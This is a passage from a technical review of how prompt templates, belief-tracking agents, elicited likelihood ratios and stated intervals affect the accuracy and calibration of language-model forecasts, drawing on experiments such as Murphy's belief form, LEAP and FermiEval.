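| Step-by-step reasoning | 17.2 points | +0.017 | −0.016 |
| Base rate first | 15.9 points | +0.012 | −0.016 |
| Cases out of 100 | 15.2 points | +0.010 | −0.019 |

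The Bayesian prompt made the models' forecasts bolder, meaning further from 50%, and the penalty for that boldness is about equal to the prompt's whole loss in accuracy. Almost nothing offset the penalty, because the extra movement was about as likely to hurt as to help. Step-by-step reasoning also made the forecasts bolder, but mostly in the right direction, so the gain outweighed the penalty. Boldness alone therefore can't explain why the Bayesian prompt hurt accuracy and step-by-step reasoning didn't.

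Mimicry may explain the unhelpful boldness. The Bayesian prompt told the models to update after each new piece of information, but they received none and had to rely on memory. Some of what they recalled had probably shaped the prior already, and counting it twice would make the forecast too bold. But the analysis covers only final forecasts, so it can't show whether the individual updates were too large.

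The prompt with five candidates worsened forecasts at least as much as the Bayesian prompt, without mentioning priors. Its loss was also well above what bolder forecasts alone would explain, so its forecasts must have become worse at favouring the right side. This makes it less likely that the word "Bayesian" caused a special kind of failure.

Bold forecasts were risky on these questions because many were about whether a share price or an exchange rate would rise, which is hard for anyone to predict. A template that encourages large updates might do less harm on questions where good evidence exists and the model can find it.

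### Prompts for models with access to news

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has tested prompts for models that do receive news. *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting* (Wilson, 2025) describes one such test, in which a program wrote and improved the prompts. The program started with 25 prompts, kept the five that scored best on 112 training questions, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro modify and combine them. It continued until it had tried 100 prompts, and the best few were then tested on 230 questions.

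The questions were still open, so Wilson scored each forecast as though the Metaculus community's probability were the true one. On this scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and copying the community scores 38.8. GPT-4.1 scored 21.5 with its best new prompt and 15.0 with Metaculus's usual prompt. The much smaller GPT-4.1-nano scored 11.7 with its best new prompt and −6.4 with the usual one. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, did worse with both of its new prompts (16.3 and 18.1) than with the usual one (20.3).

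The usual prompt is also a structured template, but the model fills almost all of it with text. The model writes how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to "no" and another that leads to "yes". The only number it has to estimate is the probability at the end. The best prompts for GPT-4.1 relied heavily on having opposing sides attack each other's case.

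Wilson also noticed that prompts with "Bayesian" in their names seemed to do worse than the usual prompt, but warned readers to take this "with a grain of salt". Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a summary of 11 of the platform's analyses, reports the same pattern in a second round of the project. The difference was statistically significant in both rounds, but the samples were small and a prompt's name is only a rough guide to its contents, so this is modest support for the earlier result. Still, it suggests that the problem isn't limited to models that have no news to update on.

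The optimized prompt for GPT-4.1 lost its advantage in a live tournament in autumn 2025, averaging 2.76 points per question over about 350 questions while the baseline prompt averaged 4.71. Metaculus lists several untested explanations, including out-of-date community forecasts. Whatever the cause, a template that brings a model's forecasts closer to the crowd's may not make them more accurate.

A survey of the people who entered bots in that tournament gives some further support for base rates. Of the top 15 prize winners, 40% reported calculating base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the lower half of winners. But people who do this may also be more careful in other ways, and the survey can't separate the effect of that care from the effect of using base rates. After a similar survey of 48 entrants in spring 2026, Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best?* recommended putting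 more effort into a bot's research than into its reasoning. One of the main themes of *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers Spring 2026* was that extra structure made bots worse, though many of the bot makers had not been able to run controlled comparisons.

### An agent that rewrites its belief

Kevin Murphy's Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, the main agent in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, does better with a version of prior-and-update in which the model writes each new probability itself. An alternative design, which used the 0-to-10 typicality ratings described earlier and applied Bayes' rule explicitly, was less accurate.

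The agent begins with the question and, where possible, a starting number. For questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, this is the current market price or crowd forecast. For questions based on data series, it can be the base rate for that type of question. The agent then repeats a loop of up to 10 steps:

1. The model writes its current belief and chooses an action, such as a web search.
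2. Software carries out the action and filters out search results from after the forecast date.
3. The belief and the results go into the model's history, and the model writes a revised belief at the next step.

The model records its belief on a form with a probability, a confidence level of low, medium or high, evidence for and against, and questions still to investigate. It must cite a search result for each piece of evidence and explain why its probability changed. It can submit a final probability at any point. Murphy averages the results of five separate runs.

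Nothing in a prior-and-update template checks that a revision follows Bayes' rule, though the process looks like Bayesian updating. If a model raises its forecast from 40% to 70%, the template records the model's explanation, but the model chooses the size of the change.

Murphy reports accuracy using the Brier Index, which turns the Brier score into a scale where higher is better:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √mean Brier score)

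On the index, a perfect forecaster scores 100, and someone who always says 50% scores 50. A mean Brier score of 0.04 gives an index of 80. The same gain in points reflects a smaller improvement in Brier score higher on the index. Going from 50 to 53 lowers the Brier score by 0.029, while going from 80 to 83 lowers it by only 0.011. The Bayesian prompt would raise a typical 2024 model's Brier score from about 0.215 to 0.245, lowering its index by about 3.1 points.

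Murphy tested the belief form by comparing the agent with a version that had the same search tools but no form. Both versions answered about 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025, half of them market questions. The table shows the result for each model.

| Model | Brier Index without belief | Change with belief (95% interval) | Change on market questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.16 | +3.00 (1.95 to 4.25) | +5.34 |
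| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.26 | +1.99 (1.12 to 3.02) | +4.06 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.18 | −0.42 (−0.86 to 0.002) | −0.62 |

The belief form helped both Gemini models, almost entirely on market questions. For GPT-5.4, the interval just includes zero, so the form may have made no difference or done slight harm. Adding multipliers in AuditForecast slightly improved GPT-5.4's score, so the model seems able to use a template. But a developer can't assume that a form that helps one model will help another.

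### Was it the number that helped?

Murphy's comparison removes the whole belief, which contains organized lists of evidence and a list of questions to investigate next, as well as a running probability. The gain could come from any of these; the questions, for example, might lead to better searches. Testing a version that kept the lists but dropped the probability would help separate these explanations.

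The prompts also differed in that only the version with a belief required the model to estimate a base rate before searching. Some of the gain may therefore come from that estimate. Base rates were also the only kind of early number that looked mildly useful in the older experiments.

Changes to a prompt can have effects of this size. When Murphy tested forecasts made without search, the agent's normal prompt scored 70.6 and the older prompt that forbids refusal scored 65.3. Both prompts require a probability at the end, so the 5.3-point gap must come from something else in the wording.

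On the market questions, submitting the market price unchanged scores 81.5. Without the belief form, all three models scored between 78.9 and 80.4, even though they had seen the price. With the form, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.2 and Gemini 3 Flash 83.1. Writing down a probability at every step may have kept these two models from moving away from a good starting number in response to weak evidence.

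The spread between runs fits this explanation. On market questions, the standard deviation of Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts across repeated runs fell from 9.4 percentage points to 3.0 when it used the form. Gemini 3 Flash's fell from 10.5 to 3.2, while GPT-5.4's rose slightly. The two Gemini models are also the ones whose accuracy the form improved. Murphy suggests that greater stability or better searches might explain the improvement, but doesn't claim to know which is right.

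In another experiment, Murphy had Gemini 3.1 Pro answer 100 new questions in two ways. One version could see its whole history, while the other kept only its latest belief and the latest search result. Among the 92 questions with complete results, the version with less history scored 2.40 points higher, with an interval from −0.17 to 4.36. Discarding the earlier material did no detectable harm, so the belief probably preserved most of what the model needed.

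### What supported 0.28?

Murphy gives a full example of how the probability can change. The question was whether the website WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before 1 July 2025. President Trump had ordered the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico in January. The question came from a Metaculus tournament and had no market price. This is one run by Gemini 3.1 Pro:

| Step | Probability | What the agent found or wrote |
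|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | No information |
| 1 | 0.05 | Attempts to rename places usually fail, with a base rate below 1% |
| 2 | 0.65 | The president had signed an order, and Google Maps had changed its label |
| 3–8 | 0.65 | Several inconclusive searches |
| 9 | 0.65 | WorldAtlas uses static map images |
| 10 | 0.28 | Static sites take one to three years to update |

The site didn't make the change in time, so 0.28 was a fairly good forecast. The support for the individual numbers is much weaker.

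The 0.50 stands for a lack of information, and no evidence supports it. The agent cites a base rate for the 0.05, but that rate is below 1%, and the agent doesn't explain why its number is at least five times as high. The base rate also describes renaming attempts in general, so it is a poor match for a case in which a president has ordered the change and other mapmakers have begun to follow.

Going from 0.05 to 0.65 multiplies the odds by about 35. A large increase is reasonable, because without the order, WorldAtlas would have had almost no reason to use the new name. But nothing in the trace supports a factor of 35 over a factor of 10, which would have given 0.34.

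The final drop is the strangest update because no new search result caused it. According to Murphy, the agent had already seen signs that the site used old, static pages, but only put them together when it was about to submit. Its earlier estimate of 0.65 therefore left out evidence it already had. The reason it gave for 0.28 also supports an even lower probability. If static sites take one to three years to update, a change ordered in January 2025 would not appear until 2026 at the earliest, well after the July deadline.

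The second decimal place means little, because forecasts vary widely when the question is repeated. The five runs all started at 0.50 but followed different searches, and their final forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.20. One run ended at 0.28. The other four, which did not include the point about static maps, averaged about 0.64, bringing the overall average to 0.57. Averaging usually helps, but here it gave a Brier score of 0.32, worse than the 0.08 for the 0.28 forecast alone or the 0.25 for a plain 50% forecast.

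Murphy picked this question to illustrate the method, and its runs disagreed far more than runs on market questions typically did. It shows what can happen when the agent has no market price to start from. Readers can use the agent's written reasons to find weak steps, but those reasons don't make 0.28 better supported than 0.2 or 0.35. They also may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

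### Carrying a belief from one date to the next

The WorldAtlas agent revised its belief several times in one sitting. A forecaster may also need to return to a question weeks later, using the earlier posterior as the new prior. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. The models forecast 230 Polymarket events that had already ended, each as of several past dates, using only news published by each date.

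In one condition, the model started afresh on each date. In the other, it received a notebook that it had written on the previous date, with its assessment, the supporting evidence and open questions. The notebook improved the average Brier score for six models and worsened it for the other six. Most of the changes were small. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 0.589 to 0.605, for example, and GPT-5.4 from 0.586 to 0.583. (These scores add up the errors for every possible outcome, so they are higher than the yes-or-no scores given earlier.)

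Even some of the improvements had little to do with better judgement. With the notebook, GPT-5.6 Sol's score improved from 0.554 to 0.546, the best of any model. But the notebook also reduced the share of its answers that were unusable from 4.49% to 0.53%, and Ye and colleagues scored every unusable answer as if the model had given all outcomes equal probability. Where both versions gave a usable forecast, the notebook made the score worse by 0.001. Murphy left the model Kimi K2.5 out of the belief comparison because of a similar problem. It submitted a forecast in 82.4% of its market runs with the belief form, but in only 6.2% without it.

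The models did respond to new information. Ye and colleagues found that without the notebook, the average score improved from 0.670 on the earliest third of each event's forecast dates to 0.606 on the latest third. Scores improved most between dates when there was more new evidence. With the notebook, the improvement was nearly the same, from 0.671 to 0.612. Revising an explicit earlier belief gave the models no overall advantage over rereading the news and starting from scratch.

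The notebook lowered the cost of a forecast by 8% to 33% for the five commercial models, because they repeated less of their research. GPT-5.5's cost fell from $5.85 to $3.90 per forecast, with no clear change in accuracy.

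## Can models supply usable likelihood ratios?

The notebook and the belief form both let the model decide how far each piece of news should move its forecast. A template can instead ask the model only for likelihood ratios and have a program combine them. Two experiments from 2026 tried this, with opposite results. In one, the ratios did worse than the model's own running judgement. In the other, they did better than a forecast the model made from reading all the evidence at once, with about half the calibration error.

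### From ratings to ratios

The less favourable result comes from *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, in which Murphy replayed evidence that the agent had already collected. Logarithms make the calculation easier to follow, because they turn multiplication into addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + α × (sum of the log likelihood ratios)

When α is 1, this is the ordinary form of Bayes' rule. For the bridge, the natural logarithm of the prior odds is −2.20, and the three ratios add 1.39, 1.10 and 0.69. The total of 0.98 corresponds to the same 73% as before. A ratio below 1 has a negative logarithm, so it lowers the probability.

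The method for getting ratios from the model comes from *Bayesian Orchestration of Multi-LLM Agents for Cost-Aware Sequential Decision-Making* (Amin, 2026). Gemini 3 Flash gives each set of search results two typicality ratings from 0 to 10, one for yes and one for no, in separate calls. Murphy's program adds 0.5 to each rating and divides the yes rating by the no rating, so ratings of 8 and 2 give 8.5/2.5, or 3.4. The added 0.5 prevents division by zero and keeps every ratio between 1/21 and 21.

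These ratings are only a stand-in for likelihoods. The instructions don't specify that an 8 should mean four times as probable as a 2. The scale is also too coarse for evidence that is rare whether or not the hypothesis is true. Suppose a minister visits 3% of the bridges that will open on time and 1% of those that won't. A visit has a likelihood ratio of 3, but a model could reasonably rate it 0 in both cases, which gives a ratio of 1.

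Murphy also tried asking for the log ratio directly, in one call. The values were inflated and often had the wrong sign, and the forecasts were worse throughout. A wrong sign does more damage than a wrong size because if evidence for "yes" lowers the forecast, shrinking the update reduces the harm but can't make the update helpful.

### The test on 80 questions

The versions differed in what the model saw when it rated each new search result. The prior was the market price where there was one and 50% otherwise. The table gives the main results, with the value of α that worked best for each version.

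| Method | Best α | Brier Index | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | – | 63.08 | 0.117 |
| Ratings of the new results alone | 0.05 | 63.11 | 0.114 |
| Ratings, with the search query and all earlier results | 0.00 | 63.08 | 0.117 |
| Ratings, with the query and the evidence listed on the belief form | 0.35 | 64.93 | 0.097 |
| The same, with short summaries of new and earlier results | 0.35 | 65.73 | 0.103 |
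| The model's running judgement | – | 70.38 | 0.083 |

The best version closed a little over a third of the gap between the prior and the running judgement. That gain is uncertain, because Murphy picked each α on the same 80 questions that produced the scores. The candidate values included 0, which ignores the evidence, so no version could score worse than the prior. For the version with all the earlier results in view, the best α was 0.

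Murphy gives an interval for only one comparison. Removing the belief form's evidence from the best version raised the Brier score by 0.006, with an interval from −0.012 to 0.029. That interval is wide compared with the best version's total gain over the prior, about 0.019, so 80 questions may be too few to confirm the gain. The running judgement's lead over the best version is larger, about 0.030, but some of it could come from a stronger model. The ratings came from Gemini 3 Flash, while the replayed judgements may have come from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Murphy uses for its main results.

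### Evidence counted twice

The factor α is a tempering exponent, because multiplying a log ratio by α is the same as raising the ratio to the power α. An exponent below 1 weakens every update, which corrects for overlapping evidence. If two articles repeat the same press release and each is given a ratio of 3, multiplying the ratios gives 9, but raising each ratio to the power 0.5 first gives 3.

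Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a more selective correction that gives each source its own exponent. A program adjusts the exponent according to how well that source has done on past cases. Murphy used a single exponent for all the evidence and did not fit the ratings to past outcomes. *Position* treats a model's output as a noisy measurement and would use known outcomes to learn how much weight each measurement deserves. Repeated calls to one model share its errors, so the evidence they provide overlaps. The paper argues for this design but does not test it.

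The choice of correction makes a large difference to the bridge. Suppose the bus company did print its timetable because of the load test.

| Treatment of the evidence | Probability of opening on time |
|---|---|
| Use all three ratios in full | 73% |
| Drop the load test (ratio 3) and keep the timetable | 47% |
| Drop the timetable (ratio 2) and keep the load test | 57% |
| Apply an exponent of 0.5 to the load test and the timetable | 52% |
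| Apply an exponent of 0.35 to all three | 25% |

Dropping a duplicate leaves the early deck's ratio at 4. Applying a single exponent of 0.35 to all the evidence lowers that ratio to 1.6, even though the deck overlaps with nothing. If most of the evidence is independent, this greatly understates its strength. Murphy's low exponents could also reflect either repeated evidence or ratings that were too extreme from the start, and we can't tell which from the exponent alone.

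On market questions, the market price is another likely source of overlap because it already reflects news that traders have read. If a search finds the same news, multiplying the odds by its likelihood ratio counts the news twice, even when the ratio is accurate. This could partly explain why such small exponents worked best. The model's running judgement can avoid the double counting by leaving the market price unchanged.

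Amin's experiment tested the method without these problems. Five models rated 1,000 invented résumés against each of four candidate levels, and a program took the median rating and applied Bayes' rule. When a simulated phone interview seemed worth the cost, the program added its notes. Expected calibration error was 0.09, compared with 0.18 when GPT-4o scored each résumé directly.

However, Amin generated each interview from the candidate's level without reference to the résumé, so the two pieces of evidence were independent by design. The prior was also exactly right, because Amin had used the same percentages to decide how many candidates to invent at each level. With equal prior probabilities for the four levels, the error rose to 0.16. With GPT-4o as the only rater, the error was 0.15, so much of the improvement came from combining models.

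### Labels that a program turns into numbers

LEAP, the system that Chen and colleagues tested, gave the more favourable result. It starts with a fixed set of search results and uses the verbal labels, repeated readings and separately estimated prior described earlier. Where past data exist, a program rather than the model computes the prior. To guard against overlapping evidence, the model reads each item without seeing the others and names its original source, and the program keeps only one item from each source.

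A fixed table converts the labels into likelihoods. On questions where several options can be true, "strong support" for an option means an 85% chance of seeing the evidence if the option is true and a 15% chance if it is false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 5.67 (natural logarithm 1.735). Strong opposition reverses the two percentages, and irrelevant evidence gets a ratio of about 1. Where a program can verify an option, the percentages are 99.5% and 0.5%, a ratio of 199. Questions with a single right answer have a similar table.

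If a model labelled all three items about the bridge as strong support, this table would give 95%, or 78% after the program dropped one item for sharing a source. The differences between ratios of 4, 3 and 2 would disappear. Anyone can trace the 5.67 to the table, and the same label always produces it, but that doesn't show that 5.67 is the right ratio for strong support. Chen and colleagues set the values before their final runs and didn't fit them to outcomes, so some of the unsupported precision now comes from the people who wrote the table instead of the model.

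For questions with a numerical answer, the model extracts a value from each item and the program assigns the uncertainty, so the model doesn't have to express the value's reliability as a number. The program assigns a small standard deviation to a recent, direct measurement from a good source and a very large one to a general headline.

### How LEAP performed

The benchmark has 347 questions, of which 157 are forecasts. The other 190 come from GAIA and BrowseComp, which test whether a model can find existing information, and Chen and colleagues rewrote most of them as multiple-choice questions. In one question, the model has to identify a cathedral from clues about its history. For comparison, the same model read all the evidence at once and gave a forecast. The table compares this single reading with LEAP on the questions that had a fixed list of options.

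| Model | Accuracy, single reading | Accuracy, LEAP | Brier score, single reading | Brier score, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.4% | 64.1% | 0.231 | 0.237 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62.7% | 65.4% | 0.233 | 0.234 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59.3% | 61.0% | 0.264 | 0.252 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.7% | 68.7% | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Grok 4.20 Fast | 63.1% | 71.3% | 0.297 | 0.192 |

LEAP improved accuracy for every model, but the Brier score improved clearly for only two and modestly for a third. The models whose single readings scored worst gained the most. Chen and colleagues also applied LEAP to evidence collected by four other agent systems, and it lowered the Brier score by 0.13 to 0.24.

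It is safest to compare these Brier scores only with one another. Chen and colleagues give a formula that averages the squared error over a question's options. With that formula, a model that was always certain and right 65% of the time would score 0.175 on four-option questions, and every score in the table is worse than that. The scores must come from a different formula, unless most questions had only two or three options.

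Expected calibration error fell from 0.184 to 0.088 on a subset of 60 questions, all answered by GPT-5.4-mini. Chen and colleagues use this result to explain the flat Brier scores of DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They suggest that LEAP spreads its probabilities more cautiously, and so scores worse when the single reading is confident and right. That may be true, but the calibration figures come from a model whose Brier score did improve, so they aren't evidence of what happened with the other two.

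The cathedral question illustrates the more cautious forecasts. In a single reading, the model assigned 85% to the wrong cathedral, while LEAP assigned 54% to the right one. On another question, LEAP had no usable evidence and assigned 25% to each of four dates, while the single reading assigned 63% to a wrong date. The program returns the prior when it finds no usable evidence, which works much like an escape value but doesn't require the model to say that it doesn't know.

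### Which parts made the difference?

Chen and colleagues removed parts of LEAP one at a time and also gave the single reading some of LEAP's advantages. All these results come from the same 60 questions.

| Version | Tokens per question | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reading | 5,733 | 0.269 | 0.184 |
| Single reading with LEAP's prior | 6,521 | 0.251 | 0.151 |
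| Average of two readings with LEAP's prior | 11,753 | 0.250 | 0.147 |
| Linear opinion pool | – | 0.239 | 0.112 |
| LEAP | 11,508 | 0.206 | 0.088 |
| LEAP without the prior | – | 0.281 | 0.213 |
| LEAP without source grouping | – | 0.230 | 0.158 |
| LEAP without repeated readings | 5,869 | 0.222 | 0.122 |

The prior matters most. Without it, LEAP did worse than the single reading on both measures, much as a poor prior hurt Amin's system. But access to the prior accounts for only about a third of LEAP's advantage in calibration. A second reading, which roughly matched LEAP's token use, brought almost no improvement.

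A linear opinion pool averages probability distributions instead of multiplying likelihoods. It produced about three quarters of the improvement in calibration and about half of the improvement in Brier score, so a good part of the benefit doesn't depend on Bayes' rule. But several independent items that all favour one answer should make a forecaster more confident than any one of them would, and averaging can't do this.

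Source grouping only cut the average number of items per question from 5.12 to 4.37, yet it lowered the calibration error from 0.158 to 0.088. A stricter rule, which grouped everything from the same website, left an average of 3.72 items. It lowered the error to 0.080 but raised the Brier score to 0.214, probably because it also discarded some useful evidence.

Reading each item repeatedly helped somewhat less. The listed settings specify ten readings per item, but the token count only doubled, so these runs may have used fewer than ten.

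Source grouping can miss repeated evidence. In a worked example, LEAP forecast Apple's highest share price on 23 January 2026. It built its prior from the latest seven daily highs, then added the previous day's high as evidence, although that price would already have been among the seven. The program checks for shared sources only among the evidence items, so it counted the price twice. By the figures in the example, this reduced the standard deviation of the forecast from about $6.40 to $5.70. The actual high, $249.41, was well inside the forecast range either way.

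With only 60 questions, the smaller differences in the table could easily be chance. Chen and colleagues report that calibration error on the forecasting questions alone fell from 0.205 to 0.101, which suggests that the lookup questions don't explain the whole result. That breakdown needs some caution, because LEAP's overall score on the benchmark's main measure is 0.728, while its scores on the three sources are 0.728, 0.707 and 0.729. These can average 0.728 only if hardly any of the 60 questions came from GAIA, the source with the lowest score.

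### Why the results differ

The two experiments used different baselines. LEAP beat a model that read everything once, whereas Murphy's elicited ratios lost to a model that had revised its belief after every search. Both results would be consistent with revising after every search working best, eliciting likelihoods second best and reading everything once worst, but neither experiment compared all three on the same evidence.

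Murphy and LEAP also divided the evidence differently. Each of Murphy's observations is everything a search step returned, about 7,600 characters on average, and can contain several articles. LEAP's items are single pages or extracts, so a program can drop a page that repeats another. It can't drop only the repeated part of a Murphy observation, because the whole observation received one rating.

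LEAP hides all other evidence from the model, while Murphy's ratings improved when the model could see an organized list of what the agent already knew. These findings are compatible because a model can give less weight to a repeated report if it sees the earlier evidence, but otherwise needs a program to remove the repeats first. LEAP without source grouping had neither protection, and its calibration error was nearly as high as that of the single reading. However, Murphy's ratings became useless when the model saw the full text of earlier search results, perhaps because there was too much of it.

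Labels may be easier for models to use than free numbers. Murphy's direct requests for a log ratio failed badly, and bounded ratings did better, but LEAP's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labels. In *BIRD* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a model identifies relevant factors and makes coarse judgements about them, and the system then fits an explicit Bayesian network to those judgements. The resulting probabilities were 30% better than those the model stated directly. This is separate but only modest evidence for labels, because the models are from 2024 or earlier and the network also contributes to the gain.

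The questions differ too. More than half of the questions in LEAP's benchmark already have answers, and a single page can be enough to find one. Murphy's questions are all about the future, and many concern prices or other data series that news is little help in predicting. Ratios close to 1 are often correct for such questions, and a model that rates typicality from 0 to 10 may seldom produce them.

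### Does the exact strength matter?

Chen and colleagues also halved and doubled the strength of all the likelihoods. This works like Murphy's exponent, so "strong support" becomes a ratio of 2.4 at half strength and 32 at double strength.

| Strength | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.217 | 0.101 |
| Normal | 0.206 | 0.088 |
| Double | 0.214 | 0.109 |

All three beat the single reading by a wide margin. This is somewhat reassuring for a designer, because the system doesn't depend on someone having guessed 5.67 correctly. But the scores also give little reason to prefer 5.67 to 2.4 or 32. The benefit seems to come from knowing which answer the evidence favours and roughly which items are strong, and any further precision in the number has little justification.

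Individual forecasts can change a lot even when the average score is stable. With the original ratios of 4, 3 and 2, the bridge has a 35% chance of opening on time at half strength, 73% at normal strength and 98% at double strength. The planner's alert at 70% would go off in two of the three cases. On LEAP's questions, the evidence may often have been so one-sided, or so weak, that changing its strength made little difference. For example, odds of 200:1 become about 14:1 at half strength, which is still a 93% probability.

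This also limits what a reader can learn by removing one item and recomputing the forecast. The direction of the change is fairly informative because it depends mainly on the label, but its size depends on a constant that could be several times larger or smaller without much effect on LEAP's overall scores.

### Checking the model against known probabilities

A likelihood ratio is hard to check because the true value is usually unknown. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Nafar, Venable and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using 80 published Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables with a table of probabilities for each one, such as the probability of lung cancer among smokers and among non-smokers. These are the same kind of number as the 80% and 20% that produced the ratio of 4 for the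 bridge's early deck.

They gave eight models each network's structure, asked for the probabilities, and measured how far the answers were from the published tables. The baseline was a table that gives every outcome the same probability, which makes every likelihood ratio 1, so evidence never changes the odds. All the models without extended reasoning did better than this baseline, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, although the difference was less certain for DeepSeek-V3. The models' conditional probabilities therefore carry real information, but this comparison shows only that they are better than ignoring the evidence.

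For seven of the eight models, asking separately about each possible value of a variable worked better than asking for all its probabilities at once. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and telling models to leave out their written reasoning made no overall difference. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the ranking is a poor guide to current ones. The networks are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

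Nafar and colleagues then used GPT-4o's probabilities to classify cases in nine real datasets. One of their methods multiplies likelihoods as if all the evidence were independent, as the bridge template does. It averaged 0.61 on a measure of accuracy that gives each class equal weight, compared with 0.54 when GPT-4o classified the cases by reasoning step by step and 0.50 for random guessing. The method failed on some datasets. On votes in the US Congress, it scored 0.40 with GPT-4o's numbers, below 0.52 for random guessing, and 0.94 with probabilities estimated from the data.

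A few real observations helped considerably. Nafar and colleagues treated each of the model's probabilities as a certain number of imaginary cases and added the real cases to them:

new probability = (w × model's probability + matching real cases) / (w + all real cases)

The weight w is the number of imaginary cases that the model's probability counts as. Suppose a model gives a probability of 80% that a punctual bridge had an early deck, and the planner counts this as ten cases. If the planner then looks up three punctual bridges and finds that only one had an early deck, the estimate becomes (8 + 1)/(10 + 3), or 69%. With the figure for late bridges still at 20%, the likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 3.5. Combining the model's probabilities with samples of just three cases came closer to the published networks than either the model's probabilities alone or a table estimated from 30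 cases without the model.

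## Are the intervals and prior distributions that models state calibrated?

In that formula, the planner decides how many cases the model's probability is worth. A template can leave this decision to the model by asking for an interval or a whole prior distribution instead of a single number. A program can then rely on an estimate when its interval is narrow and wait for more data when it is wide. This works only if the widths match the model's actual errors.

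In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested this with FermiEval, a set of order-of-magnitude questions from a student science competition. One asks how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answer is about 10^13, so the correct entry is the exponent, 13. The model had to end its reply with JSON giving the lowest and highest exponents of its interval. An interval from 11 to 14, for example, would contain the right answer.

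Across three small commercial models, intervals labelled 99% contained the answer only about 65% of the time on average. The table gives the coverage for one of them, GPT-4o-mini, on 500 test questions, both for these intervals and for intervals the researchers built from the model's token probabilities.

| Confidence requested | Coverage, written intervals | Coverage, intervals from token probabilities |
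|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

When a program asked for 99% confidence, the written interval contained the answer about as often as when it asked for 90%. The form accepts only whole exponents, so the two intervals could sometimes round to the same entries. But rounding can't explain why more than a third of the answers fell outside both.

### A wider spread in the token probabilities

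For the second kind of interval, the model had to answer with a single integer, and the researchers recorded the probability of each possible answer. They added up these probabilities, starting with the highest, until the total passed the requested level. Suppose the probabilities are 50% for 13, 25% for 12, 10% for 14 and 7% for 11. The first three add up to 85% and all four to 92%, so the 90% interval runs from 11 to 14.

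These intervals came much closer to the requested levels, which suggests that GPT-4o-mini could give a wider range of answers than its written intervals covered. However, the model could reason briefly before writing an interval but not before giving the single integer, and reasoning may have narrowed its answers.

*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) adds some support. A small program trained on a model's internal activations could predict how widely the model's numerical answers would vary, without generating any answers. The program's intervals matched the model's own answers, but the test didn't compare them with the truth, and a model's answers can vary widely and still all be too low.

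To explain the flat coverage, Epstein and colleagues propose a "perception tunnel". On this hypothesis, the model's evidence supports a broad distribution of answers, but on each query the model works from one randomly placed slice of it and treats that slice as the whole. If β is the share of the probability in the slice, and the full distribution is accurate, then:

coverage = requested level × β

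With β at 0.65, intervals requested at 90%, 95% and 99% confidence would have coverage of 58.5%, 62% and 64%, and coverage could never exceed 65%. GPT-4o-mini's results are fairly close to this, but a model whose intervals did not depend on the requested level would also have flat coverage.

The hypothesis implies a remedy, which is to ask for a 90% interval many times, then take the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends. This works only if the intervals fall in different places, which Zou and Liu (2026) give reason to doubt in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*. They asked models how strongly named variables affect an outcome, and the errors in repeated answers had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. Averaging 20 answers from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was no more accurate than using one.

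### Scoring width and misses together

The Winkler score, for which lower is better, penalizes an interval for its width as well as for missing the true value:

score = width + (2/α) × distance from the interval to the true value

Here α is 1 minus the requested level, and the distance is zero if the interval contains the true value. Suppose the planner gives a 90% interval of $40 million to $60 million for the cost of a bridge. If the bridge costs $55 million, the score is 20. If it costs $63 million, the score is 20 + (2/0.1) × 3, or 80. An interval of $35 million to $65 million would score 30 in both cases.

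Raising the top of the interval by $1 million always adds 1 to the score, but also subtracts 20 if the cost turns out to be above the new top. The change therefore improves the expected score only if the chance of a cost above the new top is more than 1 in 20. So the planner does best by reporting their beliefs honestly, with the top of the interval at the 95th percentile of what they believe and, by the same argument, the bottom at the 5th.

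The next table gives GPT-4o-mini's scores, measured in powers of ten. Only scores in the same row are comparable, because the penalty for a miss is ten times larger at 99% than at 90%.

| Confidence requested | Written intervals | From token probabilities | After conformal adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

At the 90% level, the intervals from token probabilities contained the answer far more often than the written ones, but they scored worse because the penalty for their extra width outweighed the gain from missing less often.

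### Widening intervals with past errors

Conformal adjustment, which had the best scores, uses questions with known answers to work out how much to widen the model's intervals. For a 90% interval and 19 past questions, it works like this:

1. The model gives an interval for each past question.
2. A program measures how far each true value fell outside its interval. For a value inside the interval, the result is negative.
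3. The program sorts the 19 results from smallest to largest and takes the 18th, because 90% of 19 + 1 is 18.
4. It moves both ends of every new interval outwards by that amount.

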